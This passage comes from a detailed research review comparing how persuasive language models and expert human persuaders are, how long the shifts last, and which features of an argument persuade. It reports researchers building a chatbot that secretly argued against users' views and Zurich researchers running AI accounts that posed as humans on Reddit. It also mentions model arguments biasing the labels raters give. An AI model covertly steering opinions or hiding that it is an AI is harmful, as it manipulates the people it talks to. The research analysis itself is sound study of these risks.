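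A few people might have been far more persuasive than average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the models in those experiments. The method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, because nobody held enough conversations to measure their ability precisely. Without this adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the models' effect. Chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the models, so there is no good evidence that any of these people was better.

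The lead was larger among people who initially opposed the position. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of starting attitudes and 3.7 points for someone three quarters of the way up. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 for those who knew more.

### Can people learn from the model?

Human players of some board games have improved by studying programs that beat them. To see whether persuaders could do the same, the researchers gave the returning debaters a coaching tool. Debaters could practise against the model, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also see what the model would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. They used the tool in two four-hour sessions before debating the same issues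 again.

With coaching, the debaters wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to +2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

The figures in the table make the effect of coaching look smaller than it was, because the 4.6-point lead over uncoached debaters is based on the models' average across all three attitude experiments. Compared only with the models in the same experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 behind afterwards. The researchers had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so they can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of extra practice and preparation. The coached debaters did tie with a model that the researchers had slowed down and restricted to human-length messages.

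These experienced competitors had detailed feedback and a financial reason to use it, so they had a good chance of finding any simple trick that people could copy. Eight hours is not long to learn a new way of arguing, though, and someone who trained for months might improve more.

### Asking for money

A change in attitude doesn't always lead to a change in behaviour, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

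Compared with people who talked about something unrelated, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with a margin of error from 11.3 to 18.1. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with a canvasser, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more.

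The paper's abstract calls the model nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, but these figures give a ratio of 3.2. Both ratios are much less certain than the 14.7-pence lead, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving up part of an unexpected bonus is also easier than setting up a monthly payment from one's own bank account.

Participants gave up real money, so this is still stronger evidence than another rating on a slider. It also shows that the models' advantage isn't limited to policy arguments, where debaters and canvassers might have struggled to remember enough facts. A model with a short set of instructions raised more than the canvassers, who were professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for this charity for seven years.

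### Where people might still do better

All of these conversations took place in writing, which suits a language model better than someone whose skill lies in talking. Debaters normally speak, and many canvassers can see the person in front of them. The chat software also prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing before the other person had replied. The researchers acknowledge that these restrictions may have slowed people down, though they needed the ban on pasting to stop anyone from using AI-written text. They also cite recent work that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages. This makes it doubtful that seeing a person's face would close the gap, but we can't infer from it how a debater would do against a model in a live spoken conversation.

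The choice of the ten policies is another limitation. The debaters chose them, which should have favoured people, but debaters would tend to choose issues that can be argued with facts, and the models had instructions designed for that kind of argument. The models' lead varied from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten issues, so a different selection could easily produce a different average. Human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts were no more persuasive than the rest, at least on these issues.

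The people being persuaded were online survey participants discussing UK policies, and many took part several times. The models' lead also appeared in participants' first sessions, so it didn't depend on practice at talking to models. But everyone had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, and most political messages get far less than 14 minutes of attention. The lead was also much smaller when the researchers contacted people again months later.

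Finally, the experiments did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, or anyone the participants being persuaded already knew. People are often persuaded by a friend or a family doctor partly because they trust them, and text messages between friends can be unusually effective. A model that persuades strangers better than a champion debater does might still be less persuasive than a friend who knows less about the subject.

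## Do the shifts last, and do they occur outside experiments?

Most persuasion experiments record the second rating within minutes of the conversation, but a few teams have contacted the same people again later. The longest follow-up comes from the contest between models, debaters and canvassers. A revised version of that study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports the results of contacting participants again in September 2026.

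| Study | Subject | Interval | Share of the effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral dilemmas | Two weeks | 59% (deontological), 74% (utilitarian) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | British political issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | One month | About a third |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | More than a month | 49% |
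| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Conspiracy theories | Two months | Almost all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Donations to charity | About four and a half months | None detectable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), models | British policies | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), human persuaders | British policies | Five to ten months | 5%, not detectable |

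The shares are only roughly comparable because the teams used different comparison groups and calculations. But political opinions returned much further toward their original levels than belief in conspiracy theories did in the 2024 study.

In the large British experiments of 2025, 36% of the effect of one conversation with GPT-4o and 42% of the effect of another remained after a month. David Rand, a senior author of both that study and the voter experiments, told AFP that about half of the effect had lasted in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). His British figure is slightly higher than the one in the July 2025 version of the British paper. If a third of the American effect lasted, likely Trump voters would be about 1.3 points warmer towards Harris than they would otherwise have been.

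One possible reason for the difference is what people hear afterwards. Someone who changes their mind about a tax will keep hearing arguments for their old view from their party, newspaper and friends, while someone who gives up a theory about the moon landing may not hear anyone defend it for months. None of the follow-ups tested this explanation.

### Ten months later

In the 2026 follow-up, 2,782 people rated the policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, not distinguishable from zero. The models' lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. About the same proportion of people came back whether they had talked to a model or a person, and the models' lead remained when the researchers checked for bias from dropout.

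The models could have retained anywhere from about 3% to 26% of their effect, and the range for human persuaders overlaps with that, so these figures don't show that a model's arguments last longer than a person's. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect the models' effects to fade faster. A model sends long messages almost instantly, which may leave people little time to think of objections, and earlier research suggests that attitudes formed without much scrutiny tend not to last. They found no sign of faster fading, but so little of either effect remained that this was not a strong test.

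Together, the British studies suggest that most of the loss comes early. A small part of the effect seems to remain after ten months, whereas an effect that shrank to 40% of its size every month would have almost disappeared by then. The two studies used different models and issues, so this is only a rough picture.

About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants faced a new decision about giving. The earlier conversation, whether with Claude or a canvasser, had no measurable effect on it, and Claude's lead had fallen from 14.7 percentage points of the money on offer to a statistically insignificant 1.4. However, Save the Children had already received the original donations. An effect that fades within weeks can still matter for something people do once, such as giving to an appeal or voting, if the conversation happens at the right time.

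### Were participants just being agreeable?

The follow-up also helps answer the objection that participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who raised a rating out of politeness has little reason to do it again ten months later, and may not remember which side their partner took. Careless clicking also wouldn't leave a lasting difference between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that effects lasting months are hard to reconcile with either explanation.

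This reasoning supports the view that the 1.9 points that lasted are a real change of opinion, but it does not apply to the 11 points that faded. Those could be a mixture of sincere changes that wore off and polite answers that people had no reason to repeat. Fading alone is not evidence of politeness, since people also forget facts and come across new arguments.

The comparison with human persuaders provides better evidence about those 11 points. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person, so a wish to please the researchers should have affected their ratings in both cases. But their opinions moved 5.6 points further immediately after talking to a model than after talking to a person. Politeness might explain some of both shifts, but it doesn't readily explain why the models' was so much larger. In the donation experiment, being agreeable also cost participants money.

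### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Everyone in these studies had agreed to have a conversation chosen by the researchers. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. The experiment, posted on 26 November 2026, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

- One group had a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
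- Another had an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group had an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. On a policy question with two possible answers, the shift was 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 points for the open conversation.

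If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the worked example, the hidden arguments would have moved people by less than 1 point and the open conversation by 9 points, which is close to the average in the British experiments of 2025. The participants were evidently no harder to persuade than other people, and their opinions on the policy were not fixed. The comparison with the open conversation therefore makes the hidden chatbot's weak result much more informative.

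The small estimate is still uncertain. With three groups of equal size and no adjustment for people's first ratings, the margin of error would be about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could then be zero or as high as 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation. Adjusting for first ratings would narrow that range.

### Why did the hidden chatbot do so badly?

Concealing an argument's aim doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Disclosing the aim weakened the model's effect in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, but Costello and colleagues found that disclosure made no detectable difference. The biased writing assistants shifted users' views without most of them noticing.

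Secrecy may, however, have weakened the effect indirectly by limiting how much the chatbot could argue. A chatbot that persuades openly can spend the whole conversation on one policy and answer every objection, but a hidden one has to deal with whatever the person asked, and the person would probably notice if it kept returning to the same policy.

The topic may also have come up too rarely, since most people use chatbots for other things. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from researchers at Princeton, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. A single economic policy probably comes up less often than an election.

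The average of 0.034 includes participants who never raised the policy and so never received an argument. It can be split into two parts:

average effect = share of people who heard an argument × effect on those people.

The headline result fits two possibilities. If one participant in ten heard an argument and moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average shift would be 0.034, and the hidden arguments would have been almost as effective as the open conversation for the people who received them. If everyone heard an argument, the effect on each person would have been only a tenth as large.

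The researchers' logs could help to separate them. A fair comparison would be between everyone who raised the policy with the hidden persuader and everyone who raised it with the unmodified chatbot. The two chatbots would have to behave alike until the policy came up, or the two groups would no longer be similar. Comparing people who discussed the policy with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who discussed it probably cared more about it.

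Fading can explain some of the gap between the effects of the hidden arguments and the open conversation, but not most of it. An argument in the second week had six weeks to fade, while the open conversation came at the end. If the arguments were spread evenly over eight weeks and each kept 40% of its effect after a month, a little under half of their combined effect would remain at the end. The hidden effect was much smaller than that, at about a tenth of the open one.

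The rarity and small amount of slanted text therefore explain the result better than secrecy alone. A few slanted sentences in an answer about mortgages are much less exposure than nine minutes of argument, and many participants may not have received even that. In principle, a chatbot could raise the policy itself, but it would then be harder to hide what it was doing and easier for people to stop using it.

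### Is real-world influence small?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla still finds that the models can persuade people who do listen. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which models from four companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models had the largest effects and Grok the smallest.

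The dispute is mostly about how many people will listen. The 2025 paper *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* separates receiving a message from accepting it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message and measure whether they accept it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is much harder, and that this will limit both harmful and beneficial uses.

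He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would interest any campaign, but it is modest given that a model can hold a conversation for almost nothing, because finding people willing to read its arguments isn't much cheaper than before.

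CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how American campaigns use AI to hold text conversations with voters, sometimes to persuade them. At one firm, only about one in 85 texts led to a conversation (a little over 35,000 conversations from 3 million messages). The people who reply are also unlikely to be typical voters, and a brief text exchange is very different from the 14-minute conversations in the contest with debaters.

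Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further than Simon and says that success in studies does not translate into real-world persuasion. He argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so if they were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, we should be able to see the results.

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 offer him some support. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, most of it supporting Republicans, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. But the Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from one another.

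But this is weak evidence about chatbots. The advertisements were videos and images, some of them too absurd to believe, and the foreign accounts mostly failed to attract an audience. Neither resembles a long conversation with a model that answers objections. We also can't tell from an election result how people would have voted without the advertisements, since the party that bought most of them was already unpopular. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the election may not have come to light.

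Ordinary chatbots also rarely promote a candidate or party openly, which is another reason not to expect visible effects yet. In the Princeton audit, 160 American ChatGPT users asked their own accounts the same election questions in the last days before the midterms. ChatGPT recommended a candidate or party outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When it could use memories of earlier conversations, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they measured the slant of the answers, not changes in users' opinions. If the pattern holds, personalised answers are more likely to reinforce a user's views than to reverse them.

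In at least one case, a model has apparently changed minds outside a paid study. University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. A poster gives a delta to a comment that has changed or significantly challenged their view. The researchers had not asked the forum's users for permission, and they abandoned the study after a backlash.

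The Reddit accounts hid that they were AI but, unlike Kalla's chatbot, argued openly. The people they answered had asked for counterarguments. Their success is evidence against the claim that models persuade only paid participants, but it is weaker evidence that models can persuade people who haven't asked anyone to change their mind. A delta also doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations with a model raised the proportion of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The size of the effect on people's attitudes did not predict the size of the effect on their behaviour. A campaign might therefore get people to act without changing their opinions much, but it would first have to get them to talk to the model.

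Even a small effect could matter if one company applied it to enough people. Kalla's chatbot argued against each participant's existing view, so many of its shifts would cancel out across a population. A company could instead push everyone the same way. If the shift of one percentage point held for a hypothetical 50 million users, half a million people would answer the policy question differently. But the true shift might be zero, and the company would have to keep its campaign secret from millions of users, including researchers who audit chatbots for such slant.

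The present evidence supports Simon's claim better than Tadepalli's. Getting people to listen is a serious obstacle, and one good field experiment found that hidden persuasion had very little effect. But that experiment covered a single policy over eight weeks, and campaigns have only begun to try conversations with voters. Real-world influence looks small so far, but the evidence is too thin to show that there is none, or that it will stay small as people ask chatbots more of their questions. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own follow-up. Most of the effect of one conversation disappears, so the long-term consequences may depend on how often people have another.

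### When reading the argument is the job

Labelling work resembles the survey experiments more than it resembles ordinary chatbot use. Raters are paid to read what appears on the screen, whereas chatbot users may be distracted or never raise the subject. If raters see a model's argument before judging a case, it also addresses the exact question they have to answer. Some will skim it, as some survey participants do, but a far larger share will read it than would reply to a campaign text.

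The fading of these shifts also does little to protect training data, because a rater typically gives the label within minutes of reading the argument, whereas a voter may have weeks to hear the other side before an election. If the argument has shifted the rater's judgment, the label reflects nearly all of that shift, and it stays in the data even if the rater returns to their old opinion a month later.

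## Which part of a model's argument does the persuading?

A model's argument usually combines a verdict, reasons and facts in confident, polished prose, from a source the reader may or may not trust. Researchers can test which of these elements changes minds in two ways. They can remove one element for a random group of participants and measure how much of the persuasive effect disappears, or they can examine finished conversations to see which elements were most plentiful in the most persuasive ones. Removing an element gives firmer evidence, because an element can be common in persuasive arguments without helping to make them persuasive.

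### Taking a debunking conversation apart

The first experiment in *Just the Facts* used removal on the conspiracy dialogues. It randomly assigned 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to one of eight versions of a conversation with a GPT-4 model. One version closely followed the 2024 experiments, and each of the others changed one feature.

| What the researchers changed | Participants | Fall in belief |
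|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard debunking dialogue) | 333 | 10.9 |
| Told the model to inform rather than persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Told the model to keep its replies as short as possible | 137 | 13.8 |
| Warned participants that the model would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 164 | 13.3 |
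| Took the first rating before participants explained their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Two of the changes tested the measurement rather than the argument. One tested whether a lower rating meant only that participants had conceded a detail, since the statement they rated often included the evidence they had cited. The other tested whether explaining their evidence before the first rating had changed how confident they were. Neither change made a detectable difference.

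Only the version without evidence clearly did worse than the standard dialogue, lowering belief by about 7 points less (uncertainty range 3 to 11). In an earlier version of the study, with 1,297 people, Costello and colleagues reported a null effect for the dialogue without evidence. In the later analysis, it lowered belief slightly, by 3.8 points. Some of that drop may not be persuasion, since belief in the control group of their second experiment fell by 1.4 points without any argument.

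The model in this version still told participants that their theory was false, so telling them this without evidence achieved little. But the instruction did more than remove evidence, because the model turned to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Someone who thinks the government killed those victims might find that insulting, which could explain part of the weaker result. Costello and colleagues also acknowledge that the instruction removed several things at once, including specific facts, named sources and precise claims.

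The evidence against friendliness as the cause of persuasion is clearer. When the researchers told the model to inform rather than persuade, it did much less to build rapport or find common ground (1.4 standard deviations less, as rated by another model), but it used about as much evidence and belief in the theory fell just as far. In an analysis of four of the versions, heavier use of evidence and credible sources went with larger falls in belief, while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy did not. That analysis is weaker than the randomized comparisons, because a model may produce better evidence when the theory is easier to refute.

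The experiment could have missed small differences, so several of the other ingredients may matter a little. Shortening the model's replies cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and from 26 factual claims to 18, yet belief fell slightly further than with full-length replies. Given the margin of error, shortening the replies is unlikely to have reduced the drop in belief by more than about 1.5 points.

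In the second experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the researchers replaced the dialogue with a single message written for each participant's theory. The message produced an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a margin of error from 58% to 101%. Static messages also produced most of the effect in the British political experiments. A good first message can therefore account for most of the persuasion, though being able to answer objections probably helps.

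Evidence also mattered in arguments about elections. Costello and colleagues note that in the voter experiments in Canada and Poland, models became far less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using facts.

### Advice with the reasons deleted

Moral advice gave a very different result. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used the bridge dilemma, in which pushing one stranger to his death would save five people. They reused two of ChatGPT's answers from their 2023 study, one for the sacrifice and one against it, each with one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. For a random half of the participants, they deleted the argument. They also varied whether the advice appeared to come from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral adviser.

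| Supposed source | Argument included? | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved of pushing when advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice had a very large influence, and adding reasons did not detectably increase it. The analysis included 1,269 people, enough to make this result meaningful. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that, averaged over the two sources, the argument could have widened the gap by about 3 points at most, and may have narrowed it.

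Participants noticed the arguments but were no more likely to follow advice that included one. They rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29).

Krügel and colleagues explain this by the burden of a dilemma. Choosing between two bad options is unpleasant, and any advice offers an easy way out. On this account, people take the advice for relief and then look for a justification. The researchers note that people who followed the advice rated the same text as more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written it than when they thought a moral adviser had. They suggest that people who couldn't appeal to ChatGPT's moral authority told themselves that its advice made sense.

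However, the experiment didn't measure relief, and the plausibility ratings have another possible explanation. People may expect little from a chatbot and be pleasantly surprised by a sensible answer. The label would then have affected their opinion of the advice before they made their choice. The Japanese experiments described earlier provide some support for the relief account, since people who found a dilemma hard were more likely to reverse their judgment. But difficulty could also make people more open to a good argument.

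If people do justify their choices afterwards, their explanations are weak evidence of what persuaded them. In *Just the Facts*, 584 people whose belief had fallen overwhelmingly said they had found facts, evidence and logic persuasive. In that case, the random comparisons support their explanations. In the dilemma experiment, people would probably have mentioned the argument too, if they had read one.

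### Why evidence matters for one judgment and not the other

The two experiments differ in method as well as subject. The conspiracy believers had stated and defended a belief before they read the model's arguments, so changing their minds meant giving up that belief. Krügel and colleagues didn't ask for an initial answer, so their participants could adopt the advice as their own opinion. A choice between two answers also exaggerates small changes in opinion, because someone who only slightly favors one answer can easily switch to the other.

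A bare verdict is also more informative about the bridge dilemma than about a conspiracy theory. People who believe that the moon landing was faked know that most authorities disagree, so they learn little from hearing it again from a chatbot. But they may not know that the flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. In the bridge dilemma, the relevant facts are already in the question. Many readers will already have thought of the arguments that five lives outweigh one, or that nobody should use a person as a mere tool, so the only new information for them is which side someone else took.

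This suggests that it is more useful to distinguish arguments by whether they bring new information than by whether they concern facts or morals. Real moral disputes often depend on facts people lack, such as how much pain an animal feels or what happens to families after a deportation. A model could supply those facts, and one experiment on one famous dilemma can't rule out that they would change people's judgments.

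The text was also short, and the model was primitive by later standards. Deleting a few sentences of stock argument is a much milder change than removing the evidence from a 1,200-word conversation. The analysis included only people who could correctly identify both the advice and its source, which has the same drawback as in the researchers' 2023 study. The finding is best read as showing that advice can influence moral judgments without giving reasons, which leaves open whether good reasons would add to its influence.

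### Counting claims

The number of facts a model supplies is the leading candidate for what shifts political opinions. In the British experiments of 2025, the instruction to supply facts and evidence had been the most persuasive, so Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation (claim density). With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its strength is very uncertain because the range runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

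Across all conditions in the three experiments, the researchers estimated that claim density explained 44% of the differences in persuasive effect, and 75% among models that companies had refined themselves. But selecting replies with a reward model added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models and only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for roughly a third of a point. The reward model must have selected for something else that persuades people, or for much better claims.

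In a 2026 contest between models and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea by giving a group of models targets of 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, to match the debaters. Without these targets, the models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The restrictions cut the average number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 and reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points, with an uncertainty range of 2.8 to 5.5. The restricted models were then as persuasive as the coached debaters.

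Conversations with the restricted models lasted about as many turns as those with the unrestricted models, so participants had not simply given up sooner. But they rated the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the models seemed more human to them. The ratings therefore fell most for what people thought they were getting from the content, though people may also have rated the arguments lower because they were less convinced.

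Participants got the fast or slow version at random, so the restrictions caused the loss, but it is unclear which one was responsible because length, speed and claims all changed together. Someone who waits a minute and a half for every reply may lose interest, and a 51-word message leaves little room to explain why a fact matters. Researchers would have to vary the restrictions one at a time to separate their effects, for instance by having a model send its usual long messages after a 92-second delay.

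The tie with the debaters also shows that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims and were no more persuasive. The debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their facts more carefully or explained them better.

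### What 13 averages can and cannot show

In the most striking result in favour of claim density, Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average number of claims against the average persuasive effect for 13 groups of models and human persuaders. The fitted line accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R-squared = 0.89). The fit was about as good when they analysed the people and the models separately.

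This correlation is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that adding claims makes an argument more persuasive, because nobody randomly assigned persuaders a number of claims to make. A debater who has researched a policy for eight hours will know more facts than an unprepared layperson, but will also pick better ones, explain them more clearly and be ready for the obvious objections. Any of these advantages could make the debater more persuasive, and claim density would still predict persuasion. There are also only thirteen data points, and averaging over hundreds of conversations hides most of the variation between individuals, so a line that fits the averages closely may be poor at predicting whether a particular person will change their mind.

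The researchers also found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when both were in the same analysis, so length alone is probably not the explanation. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the unrestricted models were no longer clearly more persuasive than people. This could happen if claim density made the models more persuasive, but also if it only reflected knowledge or preparation that did.

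Even if the number of claims does matter, Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. More claims might give the persuader more chances of finding the argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might treat the number itself as a sign that the case is strong.

The second possibility is easy to put into numbers. If each claim has probability *p* of being one that moves the person, the chance that at least one of *n* claims does so is

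1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose each claim independently had a 5% chance of convincing someone, a figure invented for illustration. At least one claim would then succeed 23% of the time with five claims, 46% with 12 and 85% with 37. Adding seven more to the 37 would raise the success rate by less than 5 percentage points. On this account, making many claims makes up for not knowing which one will convince someone, and a persuader who knew the right argument would need only that one.

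The third possibility depends on a distinction psychologists draw between careful processing, in which people weigh an argument's content, and heuristic processing, in which they rely on a shortcut, such as assuming that anyone with so many facts must be right. The first two explanations assume that the content of the claims persuades people at least partly, but under the third, a model could persuade people with facts that barely support its conclusion.

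The shortened conspiracy dialogues count against the simplest version of the first explanation. If every claim were worth 0.3 points, as in the British data, removing eight or nine claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, more than the margin of error allows. The comparison is loose because the subjects and models differed, but the result suggests diminishing returns. That would make sense if a model given someone's own evidence can find the right rebuttal early, or if 18 facts look as impressive as 26.

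The failure of the version without evidence also doesn't show whether people are persuaded by the evidence itself or by the appearance of a well-supported case, because the researchers removed both when they forbade evidence. A better test would give some people relevant facts and others an equal number of true but irrelevant ones. If the irrelevant facts were nearly as persuasive, people would have been responding to the number of facts.

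Weak evidence suggests that the conspiracy believers processed the arguments carefully. In the first of the 2024 experiments, the effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in people's scores on a questionnaire about willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence. But Costello and colleagues used answers collected about 12 days after the conversation, when changing their minds might have led people to describe themselves as more open-minded. People who scored well below average also shifted their beliefs, by about 12 points.

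### Confident words and difficult sentences

Confident wording may also help persuade. In the quiz experiment with paid human persuaders, Liu and colleagues counted words of total confidence, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Claude used them more often than people did, and persuaders who used them more were more likely to succeed. In a statistical model, these words accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's lead of roughly 8 points. Words of caution, such as "maybe" and "probably", made no detectable difference, although people used them more than Claude did.

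In the same analysis, the estimate for total word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but so uncertain that it could have been zero. The estimate for confident words was small but more precise, so the analysis does not show that confidence mattered more than length. The researchers also looked for these patterns after the experiment, without varying the wording themselves, and counted words without considering how each was used.

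Other results make confident wording look less important. DeepSeek v3 used confident words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the 2026 contest, the models used fewer of these words than the human persuaders did, and that adjusting for expressions of confidence and caution did not reduce the models' lead. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where messages are short and the listener needs to know which of two answers is right, than in a long policy argument, where there is more content to influence the listener.

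Fluency is harder to assess. The models' messages in the quiz were harder to read than people's, although readers might be expected to favour easy text. A standard formula based on word and sentence length put Claude's writing at an American eighth-grade level and the human persuaders' between third and fourth grade. The human figure partly reflects short, hurried chat messages. Liu and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated language may signal expertise, which would make difficulty an advantage up to a point, but they did not test this separately.

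A model's prose is also polished in ways that readability formulas don't measure, such as having a clear order and no typos. None of these experiments tested polished and clumsy versions of the same argument, so they leave the effect of fluency itself largely unknown.

A recognisable style could even make a model less persuasive. Another model identified many more repeated rhetorical and grammatical patterns in the quiz messages from Claude and DeepSeek than in those from people. Liu and colleagues suggest that listeners may learn to see such patterns as persuasive tactics and resist them. This might be one more reason both models lost influence as the quiz went on.

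### Moral and emotional appeals

Appeals to values and feelings have done poorly so far. Stories and empathy had little effect on conspiracy believers, and in the British experiments, moral reframing did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. In the quiz, messages with a more positive emotional tone were somewhat more effective, but Claude's messages were no more positive than people's, so tone can't explain Claude's advantage.

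These results may show that such appeals are weak, or only that the models were bad at them. They also come from tasks that reward information, and someone deciding whether to act may need something else. Hackenburg and colleagues note that information-dense conversations were less effective at producing political action in the petition experiments described earlier. In their own charity experiment, Claude's instructions combined facts with a reason to care about them.

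Participants in that experiment rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. They thought it had done more to stir their emotions, help them plan a donation and inform them. The researchers caution that people who were persuaded may rate their partner highly on everything, so we can't tell from the ratings which technique worked.

### Does it matter that a machine wrote it?

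In the conspiracy dialogues, telling people whether they are talking to an AI or a human seems to matter little. In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*) found that belief fell by similar amounts whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. If people were deferring to AI as a neutral expert, the label should have changed the effect. In the dilemma experiment, people gave ChatGPT less moral authority than a moral adviser (2.3 against 2.9 out of 6) but followed its advice about as readily.

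Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They conclude that there is little evidence so far that people will protect themselves by rejecting arguments they recognise as AI-generated. Such a label identifies who wrote the text but doesn't disclose that it is meant to change the reader's mind.

Trust in AI still makes some difference to how much people change their minds. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the debunking effect grew by about 2 points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Even among people with well below average trust, belief fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group.

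## Do the shifts track the quality of the argument?

Much of the persuasion seems to come from facts and evidence, but that doesn't mean people change their minds for good reasons. Readers can mistake a false claim for a true one, and a true claim may have little to do with the conclusion. An argument's quality is how well it supports its conclusion, which requires true premises, relevant reasons, valid steps and no decisive omission. If shifts in opinion track quality, a good argument should move people more than a bad argument for the same conclusion.

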